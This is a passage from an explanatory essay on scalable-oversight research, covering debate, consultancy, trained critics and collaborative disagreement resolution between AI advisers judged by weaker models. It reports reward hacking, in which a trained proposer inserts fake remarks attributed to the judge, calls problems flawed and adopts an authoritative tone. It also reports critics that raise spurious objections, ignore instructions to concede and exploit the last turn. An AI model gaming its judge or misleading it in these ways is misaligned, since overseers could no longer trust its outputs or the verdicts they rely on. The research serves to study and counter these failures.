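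The researchers also tested whether a second consultant, who wrote and defended an independent answer, would help as much as a critic. For the larger Qwen models the judge's macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance, and for the smaller ones it fell by 5.6. The second consultant gives the judge more to read but doesn't check the first answer. Elasky and colleagues had earlier tried debates in which both sides proposed an answer, but gave them up because the judge assessed each answer separately, which left the debaters no incentive to engage with each other. A judge with two candidate answers could avoid this problem by asking about them together, as the best-argument question does.

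Later results on mathematics make the comparison with consultancy look less impressive. These are the macro-F1 scores in Elasky and colleagues' update:

| Proposer and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

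Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in every row, but they also did better than with consultancy when they saw only the answer, so the proposer's speeches made these judges worse. For gpt-oss, debate only recovered the performance lost to the speeches, and a developer would have done as well to leave out both the speeches and the critic. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with debate than with the answer alone.

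### Training against a judge

None of these models had learned from the judge's verdicts. A model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. Kenton also led the 2024 study in which debate between models not trained for it did little to help judges that could already see all the information.

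The new study, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, used competition mathematics. Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a critique of it. Both roles belong to the same model, of about the level of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which learns from both. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that does not change during training. It gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of them favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. In general, Alice earns the share $r$ of verdicts in her favour and Bob earns

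$$1-r.$$

Bob's reward therefore depends on the verdict, as in the holiday debate, and he gains nothing by admitting that a solution is right. The researchers used the true answers only to measure what the model had learned, not to set the rewards.

In the comparison condition, Alice trained without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy on new questions peaked and then fell. She had learned to insert fake remarks attributed to the judge or to Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete and later in almost all. She also declared problems flawed and relied on an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

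With Bob in the game, these tricks did not take over, though Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model that earned its rewards from the true answers. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the difference. A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics make it look more certain than it is. They care more about what happened after the peak. With Bob, accuracy stayed close to its highest level, and the judge's verdicts continued to match the truth for much longer. A developer who doesn't have the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that has to stop at the right moment is hard to use.

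When trained on a fifth of the questions, the model became worse at solving new problems, but its ability to convince the judge declined less. This suggests that tricks are so easy to learn because the model may be able to exploit the same weakness in the judge on nearly every problem, while a mathematical technique works on only some.

### Why critics needed a word limit

At first Bob could write as much as he liked, and his critiques grew longer. He came to win almost every debate because the judge was biased towards longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. They point out that Bob also has the advantage of going second, because he can tailor his attack to Alice's solution, whereas she has to write one that withstands any attack.

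If the critic always wins, Alice gets no reward whether her solution is right or wrong, so training gives her nothing to learn from, as with a tie.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted points for going over. He could still reason privately at any length. The limit kept the game balanced, but it may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. Fifty words are plenty for pointing out a wrong sign, but may not be enough to show why a proof that looks complete has missed a case. The limit also didn't make Bob honest. He found some real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, and at 150 words he turned to bold type and emphatic language. In most runs he was told to confirm correct solutions, but he learned from the rewards to ignore this, and by late in training he rarely conceded.

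Brown-Cohen and Kenton are fairly relaxed about this, because users will only see Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a "highly motivated defense attorney" and accept that he may even lie, as long as the training improves Alice's answers. I think this is reasonable for training, but it doesn't help a patient who has to choose between two answers now and decide whether to believe Bob.

It is also hard to train a critic to be persuasive only when it is right. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob according to the true answers, and he learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So even if a critic can recognise the right answer, the judge may not. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic to learn from.

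Giving Alice an extra turn to answer Bob's critique made the judge's verdicts more reliable when the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference. The shorter debate, without that turn, may therefore be enough for a fairly capable judge but not for a very weak one.

### Critics who misled the judge

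Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with worse results for the judge. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In the four-turn version, the critic would first call the solution correct, then attack it harshly in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

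The solutions may have improved anyway because a harsh judge can still provide a useful reward if it rejects wrong solutions even more often than right ones. If it accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still receive four times as much reward on average. A model can learn from that difference, but someone relying on the judge's verdicts would often be misled, because it rejects 80% of right solutions.

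Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies partly to the problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems and judge solutions to them well, which Kenton and colleagues think is why the team limited the model's reasoning. A critic has few real mistakes to find in solutions that are mostly right, so inventing some may be the easiest way to win. The other team's critics could also write several times as much as Bob, and its main judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Because the studies differed in all these ways, we can't tell how much the word limit alone contributed.

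Arcadia Alignment, a research group, questions whether the critic needs training. It approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest after reading a critique. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critique favoured wrong ones that appealed to the judge. Adding a critique reduced this effect, but choosing the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made almost no difference. A rebuttal from the proposer improved results on programming and logic puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs. The main tests covered only 28 problems, so they could have missed a small benefit from better critics.

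By contrast, in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, training Alice against a fixed critic was no better than training her without a critic. The two results may be compatible, because a model has many chances to discover what a particular critic misses during a long training run, but few when selecting among 50 finished solutions.

### Showing the judge two solutions

Kenton and colleagues also tried a version without Bob that is closer to the patient's choice. The judge saw two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and picked the one it judged better. The chosen solution scored 1 and the other scored 0. They hoped the judge would be harder to fool with a wrong solution if it could also see a correct one.

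Instead, the model learned to hack the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw one at a time. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness, and comparing solutions trained the model more efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred. The experiment was preliminary, and the researchers did not study the winning solutions in detail. The result fits the earlier finding that AI judges favour assertive and long-winded responses more when they compare responses. Comparing did better in Landesberg's test, but no model was learning from the judge's choices in that test.

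Using a critic for each solution, or asking for the best argument that one solution is better, might slow this down by giving the judge a better reason to choose. Neither training experiment tested this.

### Looking for the disagreement together

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, return to two rival answers but have the models cooperate instead of compete. Two strong models separately answer difficult multiple-choice questions, and the researchers keep those on which the models disagree and one of them is right. The models then try to find the crux, the premise or step that leads them to different answers, and work out together which answer is right.

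In each turn, each model reads the other's reasoning and lists every point where it conflicts with its own. For each point, it says whose argument is stronger or calls it a tie. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The process stops when the models agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final answer. Jiang and colleagues compared this with a version of debate in which neither model could change its answer.

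One of the puzzles asks how to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and which intermediate result is correct. GPT-4o chose 6, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7. The right answer is 3/7, because

$$\left(3+\frac{3}{7}\right)\times 7 = 24.$$

After reading each other's reasoning, the models swapped answers, and in the next turn they swapped back. In the third turn, Claude noticed that GPT-4o's solution, $3\times7+3$, left one 7 unused. GPT-4o had meanwhile accepted 3/7, so they agreed on that answer. The unused 7 is the crux, and a judge can check it in seconds. Claude also found it in the ordinary debate, but only in the fourth round.

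Across 620 questions in science and other specialist subjects, with two pairs of advisers and two weak judges, the average results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't respond to each other | 57.0% |
| Joint search | 62.1% |
| The stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Joint search beat debate by an average of 12.9 percentage points, but the gain varied widely between pairs of advisers. It was 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude. Joint search also did better in nearly every comparison on a balanced set of questions, where each adviser was right about half the time.

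The judge had very little to do with the success. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues counted, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. If $q$ is the judge's chance of choosing correctly when the advisers still disagree, its overall accuracy is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{both advisers end up right}) + q\,\Pr(\text{they still disagree}).$$

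The last term is tiny here, so the 62.1% mostly measures how often two strong models settle on the right answer. These judges, like Sudhir and colleagues' gullible judge, hardly supervised the advisers, so the result is useful only if the advisers are trustworthy.

### When agreement misleads

The two advisers can agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. In a test on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, only one of GPT-4o and Claude started with the right answer to each question. The judges were right about 38% of the time after joint search and about 57% of the time with independent advice from the same two models. Claude's first answer was right on 63.6% of the questions, but talking to GPT-4o often led it to abandon a right answer.

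Jiang and colleagues prove that joint search beats debate for a weak enough judge if the advisers are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Let $\beta$ be the average squared difference between an adviser's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If $\beta$ is the larger of the two advisers' values, then both end up with the right answer with probability at least

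$$1-8\beta.$$

The theorem guarantees nothing unless $\beta$ is below 0.125. Averaged over all their moves, the four models had $\beta$ values of about 0.24 to 0.27, because they were often confident when they kept or adopted a wrong answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence for joint search than the theorem is.

With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, joint search beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did about 3 points worse than debate for the stronger ones, which could learn more from direct disagreement.

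Dishonest advisers are a bigger worry. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models try to find the truth, and did not train them on the judge's verdicts. If two models earned a reward whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, they would have a reason to agree on whichever answer sounded best. Debate makes this kind of agreement less likely because one side's gain is the other's loss. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate also gives a reliable signal only if both models try to win.

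A best-argument question leaves the decision with the judge. The closest condition in this experiment has two advisers who don't respond to each other, because the judge reads a separate case for each answer. Joint search was better on average, but separate cases were slightly better for GPT-4o and Claude, at 59.3% compared with 56.5%. Separate cases also let the judge see from the disagreement that somebody is wrong, which the judge can no longer see once both advisers have settled on the same answer.

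The advisers can look for the crux without having to agree on an answer. A judge could ask both of them where their answers diverge, then ask each for the best argument about that point alone. This resembles the narrow rounds in Barnes and Christiano's debates, except that the advisers would look for the disputed point together. Jiang and colleagues did not test this procedure. Their method lets the models both look for the crux and change their answers, so the experiment can't show which of the two produced the gain.
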